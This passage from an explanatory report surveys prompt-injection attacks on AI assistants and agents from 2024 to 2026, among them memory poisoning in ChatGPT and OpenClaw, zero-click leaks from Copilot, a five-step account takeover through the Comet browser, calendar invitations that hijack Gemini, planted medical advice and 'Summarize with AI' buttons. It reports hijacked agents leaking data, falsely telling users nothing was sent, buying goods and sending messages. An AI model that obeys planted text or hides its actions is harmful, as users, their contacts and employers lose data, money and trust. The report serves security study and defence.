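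OpenAI had tried to limit the danger by having a separate model read web pages without access to the user's memories. This model was easy to mislead, but it had nothing private to leak. However, the main model then read its output as part of the conversation, and Tenable used this to pass instructions from one model to the other. In one test, a user asked for a summary of a blog post, then sent another message, and ChatGPT leaked private information while answering it. In another, a planted memory made ChatGPT leak private information with every answer in every later conversation.

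Tenable also described a zero-click attack in which the user only had to ask a question. Its researchers set up a humorous website about their own team under an unusual name, asked ChatGPT about that team, and got an answer that the site controlled. Getting a site into the results for a common question would be much harder. The demonstration changed an answer but did not steal anything, although an attacker could have followed it with Tenable's other techniques.

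Tenable did most of its work on an older model, GPT-4o, but confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. By the time it published, it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* records that when the researchers were trying to report a flaw on 30 December 2024, OpenAI repeatedly sent them to an outside reporting service that they said they could not use. An OpenAI employee then confirmed that the researchers had the right address.

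#### The doctor that was not confidential

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way to send data out of the closed environment in which ChatGPT runs code and analyses files. OpenAI had designed that environment to have no direct access to the internet. The user first had to paste in a prompt written by the attacker, such as one advertised online as a productivity trick, or open a customised version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, that the attacker had built.

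The researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked what the results meant. The GPT gave an assessment and, at the same time, sent it and the patient's identity to the researchers' server. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a GPT sends data to another company, but it did not do so here because the model treated the environment as one that data could not leave. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not.

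This is a borderline case of prompt injection. The pasted prompt fits the definition because the user did not knowingly authorise what it did, but the builder of a malicious GPT is more like a dishonest operator. The result for the user is the same, and in both cases the chatbot's false denial means that users can't check for a leak by asking it. OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already identified the underlying problem itself, and completed a fix on 20 February 2026.

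| Finding | Data at risk | Click needed | Where the data left | Evidence of criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Current chat and whatever Copilot had retrieved from mail, files and Teams | No | Employee's browser, then a Microsoft service | Microsoft reported none |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Gmail, and probably other connected accounts | No | OpenAI's servers | Tests only |
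| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Customer contacts, deals in progress, internal messages | No | Employee's browser | Salesforce declined to say |
| Tenable's findings, ChatGPT | Memories and chat history | Only in some versions | User's browser | Tests only |
| Check Point's finding, ChatGPT | Messages, uploaded files and ChatGPT's conclusions | User pasted a prompt or opened a malicious GPT | OpenAI's servers | Tests only |

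### Each fix and the next leak

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address before opening it. On 26 September 2025, less than two months after the fix, Radware reported a way around the new rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes how an email could again make ChatGPT leak data from a connected Gmail account through OpenAI's servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* lists Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub among the other services at risk.

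ZombieAgent also went further than ShadowLeak. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using connectors and then writing to memory in the same chat, but not from writing to memory first and then using connectors. A file that the user shared once could plant a memory that made ChatGPT leak information before every answer. In another test, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which automatically mailed the same attack to each address. Unlike the Morris II worm of 2024, which needed assistants that answered mail without supervision, this attack needed only an assistant that could read mail, because the attacker's server sent the messages. Radware also changed a user's stored medical history, so that ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice.

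OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after it was reported. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, claims there were thefts from real victims before the fix. The entry is labelled "AI generated". Radware, which discovered the attack, described only its own demonstrations, so the entry probably describes those as crimes by mistake.

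Copilot had a similar history in 2026:

- **June.** The security company Varonis combined three flaws into an attack called SearchLeak. One click put the user's inbox and stored files at risk, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool*. The exposed mail could include login codes, as Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reported.
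- **August.** Varonis published another attack, CoSnitch, in which a malicious link made Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft had patched it, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. In the same week SC Media (2026) reported a test in which Microsoft 365 Copilot sent out a password.
- **December.** The team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak. An unread email was again enough, provided the user later asked Copilot for something that made it retrieve the message.

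Microsoft had patched the ReLeak flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Some headlines gave a different impression. In *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Fadilpašić (2026) described a "campaign" by "hackers", who were actually Cato's researchers.

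Nearly all these flaws had a fix before the public heard of them. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception. Researchers found that a request to summarise a web page could leak the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history. They told xAI in June 2026. Arntz (2026) explained in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* that xAI had not acted by late August, so the researchers published their findings without the full details.

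#### Why the pattern continues

The ReLeak researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, according to Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. They sell security products, and the run of published flaws may also reflect more people looking for them. Not every attack improved on the one before, since SearchLeak and CoSnitch needed a click and EchoLeak did not. Still, ReLeak achieved much the same theft from Copilot eighteen months after EchoLeak, even though Microsoft had fixed the earlier flaw and described several layers of defence.

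Most of the fixes blocked a route for sending stolen data out. Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent theft is to remove one of his three conditions for it, and that the means of sending data out is usually the easiest to remove. The other two are harder to remove because users want the chatbot to read their mail, which will always include messages from strangers.

Stopping data from leaving has still proved difficult because so many useful features can send it. The leaks above used images, the agent's web browser and the environment for running code. One ReLeak attack used a link to a saved file, and another used code that Copilot ran, even though Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic. A vendor can close such routes one at a time, as researchers report them, or switch off whole features, as OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode does.

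Vendors can also try to keep the planted text out. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) introduced an email filter that quarantines messages aimed at AI assistants. The filter is on by default, but only for customers with Microsoft's more advanced security plans. In 2025 Gruss thought that neither approach addressed the cause, which he saw as the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in a single "thought process". He expected a lasting solution to need either models that can tell the two kinds of data apart or compulsory controls in the software around the models.

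### What the victims would lose

For an individual, the most damaging material may be in the chat itself. People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and taxes, and upload contracts and lab results. Check Point's demonstration shows that an attacker can take the chatbot's conclusions, such as a patient's name and probable diagnosis or an assessment of someone's finances, without reading through all this material. Unlike a stolen password, a leaked diagnosis can't be changed. Memory makes the loss larger because it combines facts the user mentioned months apart. In the Grok case, a name and an approximate location would also let the attacker identify the user.

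Mailboxes hold a lot of information about other people, so these attacks can expose more than the user's own data. In the ShadowLeak test, the leaked home address belonged to the new employee, not the user who asked the question. ZombieAgent took the email addresses of the user's correspondents and targeted them next. ForcedLeak put customers at risk who had filled in a form or spoken to a salesperson and had no reason to know that an AI agent would read their records.

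An employer can lose anything the affected employee is allowed to open. For a salesperson, that may include the customer list and the terms of current negotiations, which would be useful to a competitor. For a manager, it may include salaries, legal advice or redundancy plans. Ravia expected criminals to use thefts like EchoLeak for extortion, by threatening to publish what they had taken.

The employer may also struggle to find out what data it has lost. Breach notification laws can require it to tell customers whose data has leaked, but after an attack like ShadowLeak the record of the outgoing request is on OpenAI's servers. The planted message is easier to find because it may still be in the mailbox or the customer database. After ForcedLeak, Infosecurity Magazine advised companies to search their stored enquiries for unusual instructions. Such a search can reveal an attempted attack,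 but not whether the chatbot followed the instructions or which records it sent.

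## 2025 and after: chatbots that act in homes, browsers and accounts

The attacks on mailboxes and chat histories mostly just copied private data. A chatbot that can also send messages, place orders and delete files lets an attacker act in the user's name. It works in accounts where the user is already logged in, so the attacker's bank transfers, shop orders and messages to colleagues look like the user's own.

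*Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026), a warning from Thailand's computer security agency, ThaiCERT, describes this problem in Claude for Chrome (also called Claude in Chrome), a browser extension from Anthropic. Because the extension stays logged in, it can read and change data in the user's Google Drive, Slack or internal company systems under the user's identity.

### Calendar invitations and a house full of devices

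Two of the researchers who built the Morris II worm next tested attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, which were in public use. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used invitations, emails and shared documents to hijack Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Gemini could read a user's calendar, mail and files, operate devices connected to Google Home and, on Android phones, open other apps.

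The attacker needed only the victim's email address. In most of the tests, the researchers sent a calendar invitation with planted instructions in its title. A stranger's invitation appears in the calendar automatically unless the user has chosen a stricter setting, and the researchers assumed that most people had not. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini about the week's events and it fetched the titles. Gemini answered the question, then opened the apartment's windows when the user thanked it.

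Google had tried to prevent this. Gemini consisted of a main model and several specialised agents, and the agent that read the calendar could not start the one that controlled the home. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the invitation's title, to the main model, which could start any of the agents. Tenable later found a similar gap between two models in ChatGPT.

The researchers rated the paper's 14 scenarios using a security standard they adapted from the car industry. They combined the harm an attack would do with how easy it was to carry out. For harm, they took the worst of four scores, for money, daily life, safety and privacy.

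| Severity | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming live video of the user over Zoom; opening the windows; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings; phishing |
| High | Abusive speech; switching on the boiler; switching the lights on or off; finding the user's location |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file to the phone |
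| Low | Disinformation |

The paper rates 73 percent of the threats high or above, but its own list shows ten of 14, or 71 percent. Nearly all of them got the top score for likelihood, because an attacker could prepare them in less than a day on an ordinary laptop and the user only had to ask an everyday question. This score measures how easy an attack would be. The researchers had no data on how often anyone tried one, and few Gemini users are likely to have remote-controlled windows. The researchers also relied on an earlier blog post for the disinformation scenario, and they describe the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft. They ran all the experiments on their own accounts.

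On 22 February 2025, the researchers told Google about the attacks, and Google asked for 90 days to work on the problem. Google's published statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working. Even so, Google described its response as high priority. Before the paper came out in August, Google had added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that the defences they proposed would reduce every threat to medium or lower, but they did not base this estimate on a test of Google's defences.

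### Comet, Atlas and the user's open accounts

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in chatbot that can read pages, click and type. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes one called Comet. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing an agent for it, showed that a comment on a website could lead to the theft of a Comet user's account. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe the test:

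1. The user opened a Reddit discussion in which one comment contained hidden instructions, and asked Comet to summarise the page.
2. Comet opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address from it.
3. It used that address to request a one-time login code from Perplexity.
4. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
5. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could read them.

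The attacker could then log in to the user's Perplexity account. A long-standing browser rule, the same-origin policy, normally stops code on one website, such as Reddit, from reading data on another, such as Gmail. The rule did not help here because Comet went to Gmail just as the user would.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete, but on 13 August Brave found that the flaw appeared to be closed. Brave published its findings a week later, then discovered that Perplexity still had not fully fixed the problem. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), published on 21 October, described another attack on Comet, which used planted text in a screenshot, and one on a browser called Fellou.

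On the same day, OpenAI launched its own AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, at first only for Mac computers. Paying users could switch on agent mode, in which ChatGPT opens tabs and clicks on their behalf, for example to order the ingredients for a dinner party. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) lists safeguards. The agent could not download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer. It paused on sensitive sites, such as bank websites, to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts. OpenAI warned that these safeguards "will not stop every attack".

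Willison thought the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent closely at all times, which would remove much of the reason for having one. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, gave more detail the next day in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and had built new systems to detect attacks. It wanted users to be able to trust the agent as they would their most security-aware colleague, but Stuckey conceded that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem".

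### Whether to release such products, and whether to allow them

Two months after the launch, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company still defends offering agents. They are useful because they can do much of what a user can do in a browser, though OpenAI accepts that a successful attack could be just as wide-ranging. It argues that it can keep reducing the risk by finding attacks before criminals do, because it has more computing power and can read its models' private reasoning, which outsiders cannot.

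OpenAI trained a language model to invent attacks of this kind so that it could find them. The attacking model drafts text to plant, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it. The attacking model then reads a record of the agent's reasoning and actions and revises its draft. OpenAI trains the real agent to resist the attacks that succeed. In one test, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used the result to strengthen Atlas.

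The comparison with scams is fair in one respect, since people keep using email even though nobody can guarantee that they will never be defrauded. But copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, so an email that works on one user's agent may work on thousands of others. OpenAI also published no figures for how often attacks succeeded before and after its update, so outsiders could not tell how much safer Atlas had become. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that experts regarded the risks as "a feature not a bug".

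OpenAI also advises users to stay logged out when a task allows it, to check each action before confirming it, and to give the agent narrow tasks instead of telling it to deal with their email and take whatever action is needed.

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, said that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Alger, 2025, *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*). Its main complaint was that the default settings put the user's convenience before security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the firm's other reasons. Several of them do not involve an attacker, so better defences against prompt injection would not have been enough to satisfy Gartner. For instance, an agent might book the wrong flights at the company's expense, or employees might get it to complete their compulsory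 security training for them.

Javvad Malik of the security company KnowBe4 objected that blanket bans rarely last, and preferred to assess the AI service behind each browser. Gartner's advice still makes sense for a company that holds sensitive records. People who try Atlas mostly risk their own accounts, but an employer that allows it also risks its customers' data.

Tests published in 2026 gave each side some support. In June the security company LayerX showed that a malicious web page could make several AI browsers leak login details, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. OpenAI had fixed Atlas, one of the six affected products, but Perplexity had closed LayerX's report without acting on it and Anthropic's fix for Claude for Chrome had not worked, according to 文少 (2026) in *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险*.

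*Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (Antipov, 2026) describes two attacks on Atlas that the security company Zenity presented at the Black Hat conference in August. In both, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter on a page that contained hidden instructions. In the first, Atlas opened the user's WhatsApp account and sent the same message to every contact. In the second, it added a new delivery address to the user's Amazon account and put a tablet in the basket. OpenAI had separately protected the final purchase, so the researchers made Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to buy the tablet. Rufus treated this as an ordinary customer request and carried it out.

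Zenity's Michael Bargury said that Atlas had more safeguards than any other AI browser the company tested, and that products from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity were more vulnerable. Atlas's safeguards still did not stop Zenity's team. Zenity reported its findings in January, and OpenAI later strengthened its defences.

By the time of the conference, OpenAI had announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026, but it still planned to offer agents. The Next Web (2026) reported that the ChatGPT desktop app would get a built-in browser that can log in to accounts, and that agents would carry out tasks remotely in a second browser on OpenAI's servers.

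### Personal agents and planted memories

Atlas starts work when its user gives it a task, while OpenClaw, the best-known of the personal agents that spread in 2026, runs continuously. OpenClaw connects to the user's email, calendar and files. It answers messages, and at set times it also does jobs such as checking the inbox, contacting the user only if it finds something that meets a condition they set. It keeps long-term notes on the user's preferences and past tasks in text files, and loads some of these files into every new task.

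An email can therefore influence such an agent long after it arrives. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a single message could plant a false fact or preference in an agent's memory. They counted an attack as successful only if it met three conditions:

- The agent saved the false entry.
- Nothing in its reply to the user gave the attack away.
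- The entry changed the agent's behaviour in a later, separate conversation.

The researchers set up a real mail server and filled inboxes with harmless messages and one from the attacker. They wrote 108 cases in which a false memory could damage the user's health, finances or computer security, mislead them, or disrupt their work. They used 52 of the cases for training and kept the other 56 for the test. In training, a language model learned to write attack emails by trying them on an imitation agent. In the test, the attacker had one attempt per case and saw no response.

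The table gives the percentage of the 56 test cases in which the attack met all three conditions.

| Model in the agent | Agent checks mail in the background | User asks about the mail | User also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4 | 48.2 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4 | 71.4 | 19.6 |

Handwritten attacks, which just told the agent to save the entry quietly, never worked on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A criminal would need the skill to train an attacking model, but the trained model can then write an email for any new false memory on the first attempt. A detector that inspected each incoming email missed 92 percent of the trained model's attacks.

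The last column shows how much the attack depends on the user not asking for a report. With GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, only one of 56 attacks succeeded when the user told the agent to report what it had checked and done, but the agent still saved the false entry in 38 of the 56 cases. The user has to notice the entry in the report and delete it, and nobody asks for a report when the agent checks mail in the background.

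The success rates probably overstate the danger of false memories in general. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidate cases and discarded those in which a false memory had no effect on OpenClaw even when they wrote it directly into the files. In the computer security cases, the models sometimes saved a false memory but later declined to act on it.

### The July 2026 findings on Claude for Chrome and other agents

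In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that published successful attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from the company Manifold Security, examined Claude for Chrome, a browser extension with nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, calendar and most recent Google document. Manifold found that another browser extension could start any of the nine tasks by imitating the user's click, if it could run scripts on Claude's website.

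By default, Claude then asked the user for approval before reading anything. If the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, it went ahead at once. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 under the default setting and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

Manifold had reported the new flaw to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report, of a flaw called ClaudeBleed that had let other extensions give Claude any instruction. Anthropic had responded to ClaudeBleed by limiting those extensions to nine tasks, which was a real improvement. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the extension's current version in July, eight releases after Manifold's report, and found the new flaw still there. Anthropic had not released a patch as of 14 July.

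In Manifold's attack, the attacker writes none of the text that Claude reads and only triggers a prompt that Anthropic wrote. The flaw is in the extension's ordinary code, so a more resistant model would not fix it. Manifold classes the attack as indirect prompt injection, but "confused deputy", LayerX's term for ClaudeBleed, fits better.

Approval also failed to protect users in the July study by Choi and colleagues, which used planted data instead of planted commands. A user asked an agent to summarise the reviews of a product in an online shop. One review contained text that looked like a button for reading more, but carried the internal label of the shop's "Buy Now" button. When the agent tried to open more reviews, it bought the product. The attack worked on Claude for Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an agent called Nanobrowser. Claude for Chrome asked the user before clicking, but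 its message left out which button it was about to click and why, so the user had no basis for refusing. The attack failed on Atlas because the attacker could not predict its random labels.

The same study found worse consequences for programmers. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are agents that write and run software. A stranger could make each of them run commands on a programmer's computer by commenting on a public project and formatting the comment to look like advice from the project's maintainer. All three asked the programmer for approval first, but they described the command as the maintainer's fix. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared.

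### What a victim can undo

Nassi and colleagues scored the effect of each attack on daily life by how hard it would be to reverse. Deleting a calendar entry or switching on a light at night is minor by this measure, since the user can undo it in seconds. Opening the window is minor too, and is rated "critical" overall only because somebody could photograph the user at home through it. But an action that is easy to reverse can still do lasting harm if nobody notices in time. A burglar could get in before the user closes the window, and restoring a calendar entry doesn't help once the meeting is over.

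For this reason, the researchers recommend that assistants tell users about every completed action and offer a button to reverse it. They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, as a last resort. An approval prompt comes earlier, but it protects only users who read it and understand what they are approving.

Purchases fall in between. A customer who spots the tablet in their order history may be able to cancel it before it ships. Some web pages already contain instructions for agents to send payments. Money sent directly to a stranger is harder to recover, and whether the victim gets it back depends on the rules for disputed payments. Deleted files may be gone for good unless the user or the storage service has kept a copy. A false memory is easy to delete, but a user who has already followed advice based on it can't take back that decision.

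Messages are the hardest to take back, because they have an effect as soon as someone reads them. The WhatsApp contacts in Zenity's test would have received a message from a friend, and some might have acted on it before the friend could warn them. The employee in OpenAI's test could withdraw the resignation, but would first have to persuade the chief executive that a chatbot had written it.

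## December 2024 to 2026: hidden text that changes what chatbots tell people

As the inbox example showed, planted text can make a chatbot mislead its user even if the chatbot only answers questions. People have tried to use this to promote companies, job applications and research papers. Such an attack needs only one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, exposure to untrusted content, so many of the protections against theft and unwanted actions don't help. Blocking images and links has no effect because no data leaves, and no approval prompt appears because the chatbot isn't taking an action.

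The victim is also less likely to notice. An unwanted purchase appears in the order history, but a biased recommendation looks like any other, and the user can't compare it with the answer the chatbot would have given without the planted text. Chatbots also make mistakes without being attacked, so even a user who catches a false answer has little reason to suspect an attack. Sometimes the person who loses out never sees the answer, like the honest candidate in David C's recruiting example.

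### A camera with only good reviews

In December 2024 the *Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search feature, which only paying customers could use at the time. The newspaper built a fake product review page and asked ChatGPT about the camera on it. heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* describe the results. ChatGPT summarised the reviews normally on a control page without hidden text. When the page contained hidden instructions to be favourable, the answer was entirely positive, even if the visible reviews were negative. The testers also hid glowing fake reviews on the page without any instructions, and these influenced the summary too.

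The attack worked in a test where the *Guardian* sent ChatGPT to the page, so the result doesn't show how often a shopper's question would lead there. Search Engine Journal speculated that many such pages might not reach ChatGPT, because it relies on Microsoft's search index and search engines tend to exclude sites with hidden text. Jacob Larsen, a security researcher whom the *Guardian* consulted, saw a high risk that people would build websites just to manipulate chatbots, though he thought OpenAI could solve part of the problem.

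Website owners have long used search optimisation to make their pages rank higher, for example by adding statistics or quotations. Visitors still see the page and can judge it. With prompt injection, website owners instead give the model instructions about what to conclude, and the chatbot's user sees only the conclusion.

Hidden fake reviews fall between the two, because they mislead the model without giving it an order. False text can also mislead a chatbot without being hidden. The BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026) describes how a journalist published an invented ranking of the best hot-dog-eating technology reporters, which put the journalist first. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating it. But anyone who opened that page could read the same claims as the chatbot and notice how silly they were.

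An attacker can also poison training data by leaving false material where a developer will collect it to train a model. The model may then repeat the falsehood to any user without reading a web page, and deleting the original page doesn't correct the model. Hidden instructions on a page, by contrast, affect only the conversations in which a chatbot reads them, unless the chatbot saves them in its memory.

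### Dangerous advice in simulated consultations

People also ask chatbots about their health, where a false answer can do more harm than one about a camera. Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether planted text could produce harmful treatment advice. Their study, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025.

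The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient described a complaint, asked for treatment and later asked whether the treatment was safe. Their software added instructions to the patient's request for treatment. Some promoted a product in terms tailored to the patient's condition. For the most dangerous drugs, the researchers added invented studies or guidelines that seemed to come from reputable sources.

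The researchers tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each model through each scenario three times with the planted text and three times without it, for a total of 216 dialogues. With the planted text, the models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 dialogues, or 94.4 percent, compared with 4 of 108 without it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made it in all 36 of their dialogues with planted text, and Claude 3 Haiku in 30 of 36. In 75 of the 108 dialogues with planted text, the unsafe recommendation remained at the end, after the patient had asked about safety.

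The most dangerous recommendation was to take thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend it in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended it every time. The researchers then tried a refined version of the attack on three larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended it in four of five.

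(The paper gives a success rate of 91.7 percent for the "extremely high" harm scenarios and 93.3 percent for the "high" ones. Its own list of scenarios suggests that it has swapped the two figures.)

These rates don't transfer directly to a patient at home. The planted text was part of the patient's own message, and developers train models to give users much more authority than text from web pages and documents. To change that message in real life, an attacker would need something like a malicious browser extension, which could often rewrite the answer on the screen without fooling the model. The study also involved no patients or supervising doctors, and it tested the larger models in only 15 attacked conversations.

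A patient advised to take thalidomide would still need a doctor to prescribe it. The less dramatic scenarios are more worrying in this respect. People can buy red ginseng without a prescription, and the attack worked in all 45 dialogues in which the researchers promoted it. One of the simulated patients in those dialogues had rectal bleeding, and a real patient with that symptom who tried ginseng first could delay the diagnosis of something serious. Lee and colleagues conclude that it is too early to let patients use such models. Their experiments showed, more narrowly, that the models often accepted invented medical evidence when it came with the patient's question.

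### Buttons that plant a preference

Some companies have tried to influence chatbots' answers to real customers. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls "AI recommendation poisoning", which uses the "Summarize with AI" buttons that some websites place beside their articles:

1. The user clicks the button, and the link opens the user's own chatbot with a prompt already filled in.
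2. The prompt asks for a summary of the article. It also tells the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first.
3. If the chatbot saves this in its memory, it may treat the entry as the user's own preference in later conversations.

Rehberger had planted memories in ChatGPT in 2024 to show that it was possible. The companies in Microsoft's account did it to get customers.

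Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to chatbots in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some companies tried to put whole paragraphs of marketing copy into the chatbot's memory. Free tools marketed as search optimisation for chatbots generate the buttons, so a website owner may only have to install a plugin.

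All 50 were genuine attempts, but Microsoft doesn't report how many users clicked or how many memories changed. In a demonstration with a fictional website, a chatbot saved the site as a trusted source. Microsoft says the effect varied between chatbots and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own Copilot. The consequences it describes are hypothetical, such as a finance chief signing a contract worth millions with the company promoted in the hidden text. Because the researchers looked at email traffic, their count probably misses many buttons found only on websites.

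The prompt is visible in the link and in the chat, although someone who wants a quick summary may not read it. Users can also look through their chatbot's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Microsoft also suggests asking the chatbot to explain a suspicious recommendation, but this is less reliable because a chatbot that favours a company may give plausible reasons for its choice.

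A planted preference can affect the news a person reads as well as what they buy. Microsoft gives the example of a chatbot that has saved one outlet as the most reliable and uses it for every daily news summary. The user would think the summary was balanced. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat avoid a newspaper, but only while the planted text was part of the conversation.

### False warnings in email summaries

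In July 2025, security researcher Marco Figueroa showed that invisible text in an email could make Google's Gemini add a false security warning to its summary. The warning said the user's Gmail password was no longer safe and gave a phone number for help. TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) explains that the email needed no attachment or direct link. Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the method in real attacks. It had also updated its models to recognise such instructions, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025).

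Permiso, a security company, got similar false alerts from Microsoft's Copilot. The results differed depending on whether the user asked for the summary through Outlook's summary button, the Copilot panel or Copilot in Teams. Permiso thinks the main danger is that people will trust a false alert because the summary seems to come from Microsoft.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) links this type of attack to a Copilot flaw made public in March 2026. Microsoft fixed the flaw and recorded no attacks that used it, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026). The attacks on Gemini and Copilot worked in tests but have no known victims, and the phishing emails that Barracuda found were only attempts.

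### Job applications

Employers increasingly use language models to sort applications, and some applicants add text for the model that a recruiter can't see. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software could extract but a human reader would miss, such as white letters on a white background. They found it in about 1 percent.

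More than 90 percent of these hidden passages listed extra skills or invented experience rather than giving instructions. Such lists may also help with older software that only matches keywords. Fewer than one résumé in a thousand therefore contained hidden instructions. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article for Duke University, does not make this distinction and describes the whole 1 percent as hidden instructions. Kingery also reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Part of that rise came from an increase in the total number of résumés. The share with hidden text jumped in 2024 and then fell slightly, according to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues.

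The researchers did not test whether the text helped anyone get hired, because they thought that would be unethical. They also didn't assume every applicant meant to cheat, since some may have used a template that already contained hidden text. hireEZ leaves all final screening decisions to people.

Applicants' own stories don't show whether hidden prompts in résumés work. One man was invited to five interviews within days of posting a résumé with a hidden prompt, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). He might have been invited anyway, and at least one recruiter rejected him after finding the prompt. Recruiters interviewed for Rumage's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (2025) said that such prompts don't work and may lose applicants interviews.

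An experiment suggests that prompt injection in résumés can work under some conditions. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, all with five years of experience. Adding one sentence of praise to a single résumé raised it by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, but by only 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini responded more to a direct order to rank the applicant first than to the praise, moving the résumé up 2.4 places.

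The advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick and almost disappeared once about eight in ten did. In another test, half the applicants had ten years of experience. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved a less experienced applicant up an average of 6.5 places when their résumé contained the order, which was enough to overtake stronger candidates. Real employers receive more varied applications and often screen them in several stages, so these figures show that a ranking can change but don't measure how many people have lost a job this way.

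### Research papers and their reviewers

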